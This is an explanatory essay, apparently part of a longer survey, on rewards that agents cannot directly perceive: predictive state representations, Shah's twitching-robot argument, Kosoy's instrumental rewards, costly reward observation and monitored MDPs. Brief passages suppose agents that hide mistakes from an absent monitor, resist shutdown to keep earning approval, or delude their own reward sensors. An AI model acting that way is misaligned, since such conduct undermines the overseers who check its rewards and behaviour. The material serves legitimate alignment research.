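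Littman and colleagues give an example with five positions in a row. The action *float* moves the system one position left or right at random, or leaves it in place if the move would take it past an end. The action *reset* moves it to the rightmost position. The observation is 1 if the agent resets when the system is already there, and 0 otherwise. Right after a reset, another reset always produces a 1. After one or two floats the probability is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it eventually falls to 0.2. The agent can't always predict this exactly from any fixed number of recent steps, because the last reset may have come earlier. But the probability of a 1 from a reset now and the probability of a 1 from a reset after one more float together identify the situation completely. The rule for updating this pair is nonlinear. Littman and colleagues concentrate on a linear version, which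 uses five tests here, and they prove that it never needs more tests than the smallest POMDP of the same system has states.

Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, arrange all the predictions in an infinite matrix with a row for each history and a column for each test. Each row contains the same information as Kosoy's infinite instrumental state after that history. A linear PSR needs as many tests as the rank of the matrix, which is the largest number of linearly independent columns. A POMDP with $k$ states always gives a rank of $k$ or less, but some systems of finite rank have no finite POMDP. Singh and colleagues cite a system of rank 3 that no POMDP with finitely many states can model. A designer could not list such a system's hidden states in a finite POMDP and attach rewards to them, but its instrumental states are still well defined.

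Littman and colleagues study prediction without a reward. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, ask which rewards a PSR can represent. They take a POMDP with a reward on its hidden states and convert it to a linear PSR. Each test has an *outcome vector*, which lists the probability of its observations from each hidden state. The PSR can reproduce the reward with a linear formula if and only if the reward, written as a vector over the same states, is a linear combination of outcome vectors. For rewards that depend only on the state, this is the counterpart of Kosoy's affine condition for a finite POMDP. Baisero and Amato also show that sometimes no nonlinear formula can reproduce the reward either. Their example, like Kosoy's, has only one possible observation, so every prediction is certain and the PSR never changes, even though the expected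 reward may change with every action.

In a less artificial case, a robot moves along a corridor of five cells. It picks up a load at one end if it is not carrying one, and delivers it at the other end. It earns a reward for each pickup and each delivery. The robot observes whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between, but not whether it has a load. There are ten hidden states, but a linear PSR needs only five tests, because a loaded robot and an empty one in the same cell have the same future observations. The closest reward that the PSR can represent is 0.5 for being at either end, with or without a load. A robot that maximises this reward goes to one end and stays there.

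Baisero and Amato ran four policies for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each and scored them by both rewards. One policy computed from the POMDP and one computed from an extended PSR they propose had the same returns, so they share the first row.

| Policy | Average return, true reward | Average return, PSR's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the true reward | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Random moves | 1.2 | 4.0 |
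| Best for the PSR's reward | 0.6 | 9.1 |

They found that 8 of 63 standard test problems have rewards that a linear PSR cannot represent. They could solve six of these. In five of the six, the best policy for the approximate reward did worse than the best policy for the true one, and in the sixth every policy they tried scored the same. Small test problems are weak evidence about how often this would happen in practice. But the problems' designers were writing rewards for ordinary tasks, such as carrying loads, without trying to make this point, and some of those rewards turned out to depend on differences with no observable consequences.

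An instrumental reward cannot depend on the load, because the load never affects what the robot will see, but a semi-instrumental reward can. Once the robot has visited either end, it can tell from its history whether it is carrying a load. It is loaded if the last end it visited was the loading end. If it forgets which end that was, it cannot find out by experiment whether it is loaded now. It can only go to one of the ends and keep track from there.

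Baisero and Amato repair the PSR in a different way. Besides the probabilities of tests, their model predicts the expected reward of taking one more action at the end of a test. This extended model can represent the reward of any finite POMDP, and in all six problems it led to policies as good as those from the original POMDP. Unlike Kosoy, they place no restriction on the reward, so their model could also represent the preference for $s_+$ over $s_-$. But they calculate the model from a known POMDP and leave learning one from experience to future work. An agent with such a model of Kosoy's example could go straight to $s_+$, but only because the POMDP used to calculate the model already specified which action leads there.

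## A twitching robot that counts as optimal

A reward that depends on the history can cover things that future observations never reveal, such as the load in the corridor. But such a reward can also favour any behaviour, so we learn almost nothing about an agent from knowing that it maximises one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, illustrated this in 2018 with a robot that only twitches. The robot has no goal in the ordinary sense, but twitching is optimal under some reward function over histories.

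### A reward for doing what the policy says

Shah was replying to *coherence arguments*, which AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* summarises as advice to put consistent numbers on whatever you care about and maximise the expected total. An agent that ignores this advice can lose money. Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap it likes. Starting with an apple, it will pay to swap the apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, so it ends up with the fruit it started with and three cents less.

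The trader has made a mistake only if it cares about the fruit and money it ends up with. If it prefers histories in which it goes round the circle, it got what it wanted. Shah's construction extends this to every possible behaviour. Take any policy $\pi$ that assigns one action to each history, and let the reward at each step be

$$R(h_t a_t o_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t = \pi(h_t), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

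A robot that follows $\pi$ gets 1 at every step, for a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the most possible when the maximum reward is 1. The formula gives this total whatever the environment does, so the policy is optimal under any prior, with a Bayesian regret of 0. For example, when $\gamma$ is 0.9, a robot whose policy is to twitch forever gets the maximum total of 10.

The formula needs a small change if the robot's run can end. Suppose the robot stands at the edge of a table and its next twitch will send it over, which ends the run. Twitching now earns 1. Stepping aside and then twitching forever earns $0 + 0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$, so the robot does better by breaking the policy once. A commenter on Shah's essay, who had co-written an earlier paper with a similar construction, proposed stopping the reward for good at the first deviation. With that change, stepping aside earns 0, so the robot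 should twitch and fall. The two versions match a distinction Shah accepts between a robot that wants to twitch as *often as possible*, which has a reason to protect itself and gather resources, and one that just twitches, which has no such reason.

Shah concluded that coherence arguments alone cannot show that an intelligent machine will pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his argument as technically sound. Another critic replied that training would remove preferences for going in circles, since agents are usually graded on later outcomes. This is a reasonable prediction about trained agents, but it depends on how they are trained, which the coherence theorems don't address.

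### When the reward sees only observations

The construction works because the robot's own actions are among the inputs of the reward. Suppose a robot can press a button or leave it alone, and sees whether a light is on. There are two equally likely worlds. In one, the light comes on after a press and goes off otherwise, and in the other it does the reverse. A robot that always presses is equally likely to see a light that is always on or one that is always off, and so is a robot that never presses. Any reward computed from observations alone must therefore give the two policies the same expected total, so it cannot make constant pressing the only optimal policy.

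The result depends on the prior. If the first world has a probability of 0.8, the designer can reward the robot as long as the light never changes, with a small bonus if it starts on. Constant pressing is then the only optimal policy. But she has to choose this reward function to suit the prior, whereas one that depends on actions can favour constant pressing under every prior. If the robot has a camera pointed at its own hand, its observations reveal its actions, and she can use the original construction.

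### Kosoy's narrower class

Kosoy points out that her semi-instrumental rewards, which depend on both the history and the current instrumental state, have the same problem. For any policy and any prior, it is easy to construct such a reward that makes the policy optimal. Without further assumptions, she writes, these rewards cannot be used to distinguish intelligent from unintelligent behaviour. She thinks instrumental rewards may be a better model of goal-directed behaviour, because they depend only on the state of the environment. Being optimal for an instrumental reward "seems like a stronger condition", but she offers this as a plausible guess, without proof.

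She repeated the suggestion in a comment on Shah's essay in December 2019. She agreed with his central argument but thought it missed the claim he was attacking, which she took to be that *if* an agent is goal-directed, expected utility is the right way to model it. She granted that this claim has little content without further constraints, but added that the situation improves if we consider only instrumental rewards. She concluded that theorists should look for better assumptions.

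A lamp with a switch is enough to test her guess. At each step the robot toggles the switch or waits, then sees whether the lamp is on. Its future observations depend only on its actions and on whether the lamp is on now, so an instrumental reward is two numbers, $x$ for on and $y$ for off. The lamp is initially off, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

| Behaviour | 1 whenever the lamp is on | 1 whenever the lamp is off | 1 for each toggle, read from the history |
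|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle at every step | 4.7 | 5.3 | 10 |
| Switch the lamp on and leave it | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Never touch the switch | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A policy's total is $x$ times the discounted time with the lamp on plus $y$ times the discounted time with it off, and the two discounted times always add up to 10. If $x$ is greater than $y$, the robot should keep the lamp on as long as possible, and if $y$ is greater, it should keep the lamp off as long as possible. Constant toggling is optimal only if $x = y$, and then every other policy is optimal too.

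The last case shows that Kosoy's statement needs an extra condition. A constant reward is continuous and affine, so it counts as an instrumental reward, and every policy is optimal for it. Requiring a policy to be optimal for some instrumental reward therefore rules nothing out unless we exclude constant rewards or ask for a reward that makes the policy better than the alternatives. With this correction, her guess is right about the lamp.

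It may be wrong about a world where actions leave records. Suppose the robot gets a third action, which lights a second lamp if the previous action was a toggle. The robot can now find out by experiment whether it has just toggled the switch, so an instrumental reward can depend on that. The designer can then make constant toggling the only optimal policy after all. Twitching leaves records in real robots too, because it heats the motors and wears out the joints, and a reward could depend on either. How much Kosoy's restriction excludes therefore depends on how much of the agent's past can be recovered from the world around it.

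### Four things an agent can value

In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Xu and Hubinger classify agents by the inputs of their utility functions. They assume a clear boundary between agent and environment. An agent can then value states of the environment, its observations, its own internal states or its actions.

| Utility depends on | Example | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| the environment | a machine that wants more paperclips to exist | has no reason to prefer a convincing simulation |
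| observations | a game-playing agent that values the sight of a high score | may build itself a virtual reality, but usually leaves its internal states alone |
| internal states | a robot that cares only about inner peace | may put wires in its own brain, or change what it sees |
| actions | "twitch-bot", which values only twitching | twitches |

Some agents belong to several types, such as a utilitarian who also obeys fixed moral rules. Xu and Hubinger see no good answer to whether an agent that values its actions is wireheading, and take this as a hint that the concept is confused. Their twitch-bot assigns utility only to the immediate step, so it has no reason to avoid breaking down later. An agent that maximises its overseer's approval over a long period does, because it earns no approval after a shutdown.

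They also describe *structural* agents, which value the rule that turns their internal states into actions, rather than the consequences of each action. They convert such an agent into an ordinary one that acts the same way by assigning a utility of 1 to each action the preferred rule prescribes and 0 to every other action. This is Shah's construction with the agent's internal state in place of its history.

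An observer usually cannot tell these types apart by watching what an agent does. A woman who cares about the real world refuses to enter a perfect simulation, but an agent with a utility function over observations would also refuse if it assigned a very low value to the sight of entering one. Xu and Hubinger prefer the first description because it is simpler. They mention one exception, a world that contains only a switch. If an optimal agent always toggles the switch, they say, it does not value only the environment. A commenter objected that an agent with a utility of zero everywhere could also always toggle it, which is the same gap as in Kosoy's statement. The reply was that the inference still holds if no two trajectories have the same utility.

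*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also proposes a test for goals based on simplicity. Under this test, a system's behaviour is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models the system as maximising expected utility. A program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts the twitching robot perfectly. A program that models the whole world and then picks the action with the highest utility under Shah's function makes the same predictions but is much longer. For a chess program, however, it is more efficient to assume that it wants to win than to trace its code by hand.

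This test keeps the large class of utility functions but penalises contrived ones. One commenter doubted that it would help much in practice, because we would have to work out what a proposed machine does before we could tell whether a utility function predicts it best, and we could then check directly whether it does anything dangerous. Another pointed out that for many people, the best available model of a laptop is that it pursues some goal.

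### Tasks that no reward on states can express

Narrower classes of reward have the opposite problem of excluding behaviour that a designer may want. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues study *Markov* rewards, which can depend on the current state and action but not on anything earlier. They consider tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories of fixed length, and find that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also give efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or report that none exists.

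One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and we can restate it with the lamp. One policy never touches the switch. The other switches the lamp off if it is on and otherwise waits. If the lamp is off at the start, both policies leave it off forever, so no Markov reward can rank one above the other, even if the designer would prefer the second in case someone else ever turned the lamp on. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* objects that this preference distinguishes between policies with identical results. The objection is fair, and we learn little about Markov rewards in particular from the example, because the two policies also produce the same histories and a history-based reward would rank them equally too.

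A different example does depend on the restriction to the current state and action. A guard robot walks back and forth between a north room and a south room, and rings either a high or a low bell in each. The designer wants the rooms to have different bells so that people can tell where the robot is, but she doesn't mind which room gets which. Let $r(N,i)$ and $r(S,j)$ be the rewards for ringing bell $i$ in the north room and bell $j$ in the south room. If the robot starts in the north, the value of always doing this is

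$$V(i,j) = \frac{r(N,i) + \gamma\, r(S,j)}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Whatever rewards she chooses, it follows that

$$V(\text{high},\text{low}) + V(\text{low},\text{high}) = V(\text{high},\text{high}) + V(\text{low},\text{low}).$$

The two policies she likes therefore cannot both be better than the two she dislikes. She had the same difficulty with the reward $pq$ on the two-lever box, where the centre of the square was the midpoint of both diagonals. She can solve the problem with a reward that depends on the previous bell as well as the new one, and equals 1 whenever they differ. She could also add the previous bell to the description of the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* reports that Abel and colleagues resolved a counterexample in 2022 by constructing states in a similar way.

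*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to produce a given ordering of policies at a fixed discount rate, for each of three ways of specifying the ordering.

### What a designer gains and an observer loses

The lamp and the bells show how the classes differ. For each class, the table gives the behaviour that a reward of that class can make better than the alternatives, assuming the world keeps no record of the robot's actions.

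| The reward may depend on | Keep the lamp on | Toggle the lamp forever | Use different bells, either way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| the current instrumental state | yes | no | no |
| the current state and action | yes | yes | no |
| the whole history | yes | yes | yes |

A designer with a particular task in mind can use the widest class, because she chooses only one reward function from it and can ignore the rest, including the reward for twitching. The width is a problem for someone trying to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Someone who knows only that a robot is optimal for some history-based reward cannot rule out any policy. Knowing that the reward is instrumental and not constant would at least rule out that the robot by the lamp will toggle the switch forever, but a designer could not have used a reward of that kind to teach the guard robot to ring its bells.

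## A robot that must measure its own reward

Clippy can check its box by opening the shutter, but each check ruins a paperclip. Agents with imperceptible rewards often face a choice like this, because measuring takes time away from the task. Kosoy illustrates the problem with a robot that sorts solid gold and solid silver balls into bins by weight. The robot sees the colour, size and position of every ball, as well as the bins and its own arms, but does not know which metal is heavier. Although its camera shows the whole state, it can't tell whether it is earning any reward until it weighs something.

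In Kosoy's model, the robot observes the state $s$ itself, but only as a label whose meaning it does not know. Its hypotheses differ in their transition kernels, for example in whether a scale tips towards a gold ball or a silver ball of the same size. The designer fixes one semi-instrumental reward function $R(s, \mu)$ for all the hypotheses, where $\mu$ is the instrumental state. A robot that knew the kernel could predict the result of weighing any ball and therefore calculate the reward of every state. Weighing a ball gives the robot evidence about the kernel, and therefore about its reward.

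### Why the robot has to interrupt its work

Kosoy starts from *posterior sampling*, a widely used learning method. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, updates its beliefs and draws again. In many problems, acting on a false hypothesis shows that it is false. In the two-lever example from the opening section, an agent that draws the hypothesis "the left lever gives reward" pulls the left lever and sees whether a reward arrives.

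The sorting robot gets no such correction. If it draws "gold is heavier", the best policy is to put the gold balls in the heavy bin and never use the scale, since weighing only delays the sorting. If it draws "silver is heavier", the best policy is to put the silver balls there, again without weighing. Unless the robot can sense the difference in weight as it lifts the balls, its odds of drawing each hypothesis will never change.

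*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes this as a general weakness of posterior sampling and shows that optimistic methods share it. In its example, an agent in a corridor has a small coin to its left and a large coin at the far right. The agent sees the coins' rewards only if it first presses a button, which reduces its total reward. An optimistic agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins and lowers an estimate only when it sees a reward below it. It never presses the button, because it already knows that pressing reduces its reward. Neither estimate falls, so it always takes the small coin, which is nearer. An agent that gives enough weight to later rewards should take the large coin without pressing the button, but it has to press the button a few times to learn this.

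Kosoy's remedy is to force the robot to measure. Her algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the current beliefs.
2. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis for a random number of steps, with every length from 1 to $2T-1$ equally likely, so that an episode lasts $T$ steps on average.
3. Run the reward experiment from whatever state the robot is now in, until the experiment ends. Kosoy calls this an *interlude*.
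4. Update the beliefs and start again.

The random length matters because a fixed length could leave some states untested. If sorting a ball took ten steps and every episode also lasted ten steps, every interlude might begin just after the robot had let go of a ball, and never in the states in between. With random lengths, an episode that has reached a given step has a chance of at least $1/(2T-1)$ of ending there. The robot therefore can't keep visiting a state during its episodes without eventually running the experiment in it.

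### What the measurements cost

Kosoy's Theorem 2 gives an upper limit on the Bayesian regret of this algorithm, if the designer chooses a suitable $T$ for each discount factor $\gamma$:

$$\limsup_{\gamma \to 1} \frac{\mathcal{R}(\gamma)}{\sqrt[3]{(\tau + t_{\mathrm{est}})(D_{\mathrm{MB}}+1)(D_{\mathrm{RVO}}+1)(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}} \le C.$$

Once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the regret is at most about $C$ times the cube root. The symbols mean the following.

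- $\mathcal{R}(\gamma)$ is the normalised Bayesian regret, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- $t_{\mathrm{est}}$ is the expected length of the reward experiment in the worst case, over all starting states and environments.
- $\tau$ is the largest bias span of any hypothesis, or roughly the cost of starting in the worst state instead of the best.
- $D_{\mathrm{MB}}$, the MB dimension, measures how fast the number of reward functions the robot must tell apart grows as it demands more precision. It is 0 if there are only finitely many.
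- $D_{\mathrm{RVO}}$, the RVO dimension, is roughly the length of the longest list of states in which measuring the earlier rewards never settles the next one.
- $C$ is a constant that is the same for every problem.

If the robot has only two hypotheses about which metal is heavier, $D_{\mathrm{MB}}$ is 0 and $D_{\mathrm{RVO}}$ is 1, because one informative measurement lets the robot work out every other reward.

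The cube root comes from balancing two losses. The robot loses up to about $\tau + t_{\mathrm{est}}$ in each interlude, because it may get no reward while it measures and may then have to start its next episode from a worse state. With one interlude about every $T$ steps, this loss is about $(\tau + t_{\mathrm{est}})/T$ per step. The other loss comes from acting on wrong estimates. An agent that looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead makes about $1/(T(1-\gamma))$ measurements in that time, and the error of an estimate falls as the inverse square root of the number of measurements, so this loss is about $\sqrt{T(1-\gamma)}$. The table gives both losses for $1-\gamma = 0.001$, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored.

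| Average episode $T$ | Loss from interludes | Loss from wrong estimates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 10 steps | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 steps | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The two losses are equal at $T = 10$, where each is 0.1, the cube root of 0.001. Other lengths give a total loss that is only slightly smaller or much larger. If the robot could see its reward at every step without interrupting its work, it would need no interludes, and the loss would be about 0.03, the square root of 0.001. The gap widens as the target regret gets smaller. To bring the regret down to 0.01, an agent that can perceive its reward has to look about ten thousand steps ahead, while one that must measure its reward has to look about a million steps ahead.

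These figures apply in the limit, which may be far off. Kosoy notes that her proof also contains a square-root term, which has the same form as the bound for perceptible rewards and reflects the difficulty of learning the transition kernel. The theorem omits this term because the cube-root term eventually dominates. But if the square-root term's coefficient is ten times larger, the cube-root term dominates only when the agent looks more than a million steps ahead, and Kosoy warns that in realistic models the square-root term's coefficient could be very large.

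The algorithm also never stops measuring. Once the robot has weighed a gold ball and a silver ball of the same size, it has nothing left to learn about the metals, but it still pauses to measure after every episode. A robot with only two hypotheses would do better to weigh until it is sure which is true and then stop.

The theorem assumes that there are no traps, which would make $\tau$ infinite, and that the reward experiment has a bounded expected length. It also assumes that the robot observes the state. This rules out Kosoy's own Clippy, because the scrap metal is out of sight while the shutter is closed. She put off the case of hidden states because of its technical complexity. The guarantee is an average over the prior, so the robot may do badly in a world that its designer thought very unlikely.

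### A fixed price for each look

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a simpler version of the problem, first presented at a workshop in 2016. After choosing an action, the agent can observe the reward at a fixed cost $c$. If it chooses not to, it still earns the reward but does not learn how much it was. Kosoy treats this as a special case of her setting, in which the experiment is instantaneous and always has the same cost.

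In the simplest form, the agent chooses among several levers, or *arms*, in each of $n$ rounds. Let $\mu^*$ be the average reward of the best arm, and let $Q_t$ be 1 if the agent pays to look in round $t$ and 0 otherwise. The regret is

$$\mathrm{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t)\right].$$

Krueger and colleagues place this problem in an existing classification by worst-case regret. This regret is zero in *trivial* problems and grows like $n^{1/2}$ in *easy* ones, $n^{2/3}$ in *hard* ones, and $n$ in *hopeless* ones. The ordinary problem with visible rewards is easy, but subtracting a penalty each time the agent observes a reward makes it hard.

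The reason is that arms that are almost equally good take many observations to tell apart, about $1/\Delta^2$ if their average rewards differ by $\Delta$. When rewards are visible, each pull of the worse arm loses $\Delta$, so the comparison loses about $1/\Delta$. If each observation reduces the reward by $c$, however close the arms are, the comparison loses about $c/\Delta^2$. The agent could instead pick an arm blindly and lose up to $\Delta n$ over $n$ rounds. Regret is greatest at the gap where comparing and picking blindly lose the same amount. It is then about $n^{1/2}$ with visible rewards and $c^{1/3} n^{2/3}$ when each observation reduces the reward. For $n = 1000$ and $c = 1$, that is about 32 and 100, or 0.03 and 0.1 per round.

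These are the same figures as for Kosoy's robot, with $n$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The agreement suggests that the cube root reflects a real loss from measuring and not just a weakness of her proof. It doesn't prove this, because the classification concerns the worst problem for each $n$, while her theorem fixes a prior and then lets $\gamma$ approach 1.

An agent that incurs a cost each time it looks at its reward should look for a while and then stop for good. If it skips a look, it enters the next round with the same knowledge and less time to use anything new it learns, so a look that was not worth the cost before is not worth it now. The right moment to stop is hard to calculate. One more look rarely changes which arm seems best, so an agent that considers only the next look will undervalue it and stop too early. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that estimates how many looks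 in a row it would take to change which arm seems best. If the estimate is eight looks at a cost of 2 each, the agent keeps looking only if it expects to lose more than 16 by settling on an arm now. A tunable factor can make the agent more or less willing to keep looking. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, this rule did not quite beat the best alternative at either of the two costs tested, but it performed better than the other rules when the cost changed.

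In problems with several states, an agent can also observe fewer rewards by choosing where to look. One test environment in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) is shaped like a Y, with a long corridor that ends in a fork. The agent has to walk down the corridor whatever it does, so the rewards there can't affect its decision, and it should observe only those at the two ends of the fork. Schulze and Evans point out that if the fork comes at the start instead, every later reward bears on the choice and is worth observing.

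Krueger and colleagues ran several methods for 4,096 episodes. Those that estimated the value of a look separately for each state did best in the Y. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, methods that simulated the future and chose a single number of looks for all states did better. When the penalty for looking was high, an agent that never looked did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and an optimistic prior, and say their results are not a rigorous evaluation of the methods.

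### A monitor that decides when the reward is visible

A household robot can't always buy a look at its reward. Its owner may be out, or the nearest working sensor may be in another room. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, model this with two linked processes. The *environment* has states $s^e$, actions $a^e$ and rewards $r^e$. The *monitor* has its own states $s^m$, actions $a^m$ and rewards $r^m$. At each step, the agent sees both states and chooses both actions. It then receives $r^m$ together with a *proxy reward*

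$$\hat{r}^e_t \sim \mathcal{M}(r^e_t, s^m_t, a^m_t),$$

which is either a number or the symbol $\bot$, meaning that the monitor shows nothing. The agent should maximise the discounted sum of $r^e + r^m$, whether or not it sees $r^e$.

The environment can affect the monitor, so the robot may have to walk to a sensor or wait for the owner to come home. But the monitor does not affect $r^e$. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it loses as much reward as if she were watching, even if the floor dries before she returns. The robot therefore gains nothing by hiding a spill, just as it gains nothing by shutting the cupboard under the third vase reward.

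An agent can still go wrong if its learning algorithm misinterprets $\bot$. In one example, an agent moves between places A, B and C, and chooses at each move whether to see the reward. Moving between B and C gives a reward of 1 in one direction and −1 in the other, so a round trip totals 0. Moving between A and B gives 2 in one direction and −10 in the other, so a round trip totals −8. If the agent counts an unseen reward ($\bot$) as 0, it can look only when it is about to receive 2, and will conclude that the round trip between A and B totals 2.

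Parisi and colleagues compared five variants of *Q-learning*, a standard learning algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. They tested them on a three-by-three grid in which the agent has to reach a goal worth 1. In the simple version, the agent can ask to see its reward, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step on which it asks. The second version adds cells with a penalty of 10. In the third, instead of asking, the agent has to press a button in one of the cells to switch the monitor on or off, and it loses 0.2 for every step with the monitor on. The best policy in all three avoids any penalty cells and monitors as little as possible. They trained each variant for 10,000 steps and repeated the training 100 times, with the same outcome every time.

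| Treatment of unseen rewards | Simple | With costly cells | With button | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as 0 | fails | fails | fails | walks through costly cells with the monitor off |
| Skip the update | fails | fails | fails | knows how to act only when monitored |
| Learn two separate totals, maximise their sum | succeeds | succeeds | fails | walks into a wall |
| Learn two separate totals, put the environment first | succeeds | succeeds | fails | leaves the monitor on |
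| Fill them in from a learned reward model | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | none |

When the agent is in the top left corner with the monitor on, one total is highest for going down, along the safe route to the goal. The other is highest for going right, through the cells that carry penalties, to end the episode and stop the penalties for using the monitor. The sum of the two is highest for moves into the wall, so the agent fails by running into it.

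The successful variant keeps a table of the average reward it has seen for each environment state and action, and uses that average whenever the monitor shows nothing. Parisi and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions and an agent that keeps exploring, this variant converges to an optimal policy under three conditions. The agent must be able to reach every combination of states from every other, it must be able to see every environment reward in some circumstances, and the monitor must be *truthful*, meaning it shows either the true reward or nothing. The last condition excludes the delusion box, because the agent can switch its monitor off but can't make it display a false number.

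An agent can converge in the long run and still learn slowly. In these grids, when the rewards were noisy, an agent that always saw them learned up to twice as quickly. The exploration method in *Beyond Optimism* is meant to narrow this gap. At step $t$, the agent finds the combination of state and action it has tried least often, and heads for it if $\log t$ divided by the number of tries exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1 and natural logarithms, it aims for seven tries of every combination by step 1,000 and fourteen by step 1,000,000. It therefore explores less and less often, whereas Kosoy's robot keeps measuring at a constant rate for any given $\gamma$.

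### Rewards that the monitor never shows

The table of averages has no entry for a reward that the monitor never shows. Parisi and colleagues call a problem *solvable* if some policy is optimal in every problem that the agent cannot distinguish from the real one. A problem with a hidden reward is still solvable if that reward can't change the best policy. For example, if the monitor never showed the reward in the corridor of the Y, the agent could still learn which branch to take.

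*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* adopts an earlier suggestion to plan for the worst case when a problem is unsolvable. Its algorithm cannot tell a reward that the monitor never shows from one that it has not seen yet, so pessimism alone would also keep the agent away from places where another visit would reveal the reward. The algorithm therefore reserves some episodes for seeking unseen rewards. After $n$ tries without seeing a reward, its upper estimate of the chance that another try will reveal it is $1 - e^{-\beta/n}$ for some constant $\beta$. With $\beta = 3$, this is 0.95 after one try, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred, so the agent gradually stops looking for rewards that never appear.

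The paper proves the first guarantee for monitored problems that holds after a finite time. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case value at all but

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^5 \rho}\right)$$

steps. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of joint states and actions, $H$ is the maximum length of an episode, $\rho$ is the smallest chance above zero that the monitor shows a reward, and the tilde hides logarithms. A monitor that works one time in twenty makes the bound twenty times as large as one that always works, and the paper shows that essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence on $\rho$. The bound has little practical use as a forecast. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the factors $\varepsilon^{-3}$ and $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ alone come to $10^{13}$. It does apply to unsolvable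 problems, but there it promises only good worst-case behaviour, which may be far from the best behaviour in the real environment.

In one experiment, the agent had to reach a treasure chest worth 1 while avoiding a snake and several cells whose rewards it could never see. It learned to go around those cells, while the method from *Beyond Optimism* kept walking through them. The comparison favours pessimism, since the unseen rewards were all $-10$, the lowest value in the task. According to a footnote, the older method would also converge if it started from pessimistic estimates. Stronger evidence comes from 48 benchmark problems, where the new algorithm learned better than the old one in 43 and about equally well in the other five. It needed 30% fewer steps in the treasure task when it knew in advance how the monitor worked.

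An agent can sometimes do better than assuming the worst by generalising from rewards it has seen. Kosoy's robot does this when it weighs one gold ball and draws a conclusion about the rest. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* replaces the table of averages with a neural network, which can estimate rewards in states the agent has never visited. The paper tests this on a robot that waters eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for overwatering, and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor or asking to see its reward. A table would need more than $10^{18}$ states. In ten runs, the robot with the network learned to water the plants and soon stopped asking. Robots that counted unseen rewards as 0 asked all the time, and those that skipped the update when a reward was unseen asked only when they watered a plant. The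 same two rules had produced roughly the opposite habits in the small grids, so how a rule fails in nine cells does not reliably predict how it will fail in a larger world.

The paper also reports near-optimal behaviour in problems that are formally unsolvable, because the network applied what it had learned in monitored states to states without a monitor. This is consistent with the definition of solvability, which allows the hidden rewards to take any value. The network does well if the hidden rewards resemble the visible ones, but the agent cannot observe whether they do. When they differ, the agent behaves badly, which the paper calls *overgeneralization*. A sorting robot that couldn't weigh a hollow ball covered in gold leaf would make this mistake. The paper proposes training many reward models, drawing $N$ of them and improving the policy for the average of the $k$ models that predict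 the lowest reward for it. The agent isn't cautious at all when $k = N$, and becomes more cautious as $k$ shrinks relative to $N$. This helps only if the models disagree about the hidden reward. If all the gold balls with visible rewards were solid, every model might confidently predict that the hollow one is heavy.

A small grid can show that a rule fails. If an agent that counts unseen rewards as 0 walks through a penalized cell in a nine-cell world, the rule is not safe in general, and anyone can check the best policy by hand. Success in the same grid is much weaker evidence that a rule works elsewhere. The researchers chose which rewards to hide and made the monitor truthful, and in most of these tests the agent saw the complete state. They could also score the agent on rewards it never saw because they had written those rewards, whereas the owner of a real watering robot cannot score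 it on plants that nobody checks.

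## A robot whose model of the world is replaced

The researchers who built those grids also wrote a fixed list of states, but a robot that keeps learning may replace its list. Suppose a designer gives the cleaning robot a reward of 1 in every state of her model in which the vase is whole. The robot later adopts a model that predicts its camera images better and has millions of states, none of them labeled "vase". Her reward function is defined only for the old model's states, so it doesn't specify a reward for any state in the new one.

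An *ontology* is the set of states a model uses to describe the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls the robot's situation an *ontological crisis*. His example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designer defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

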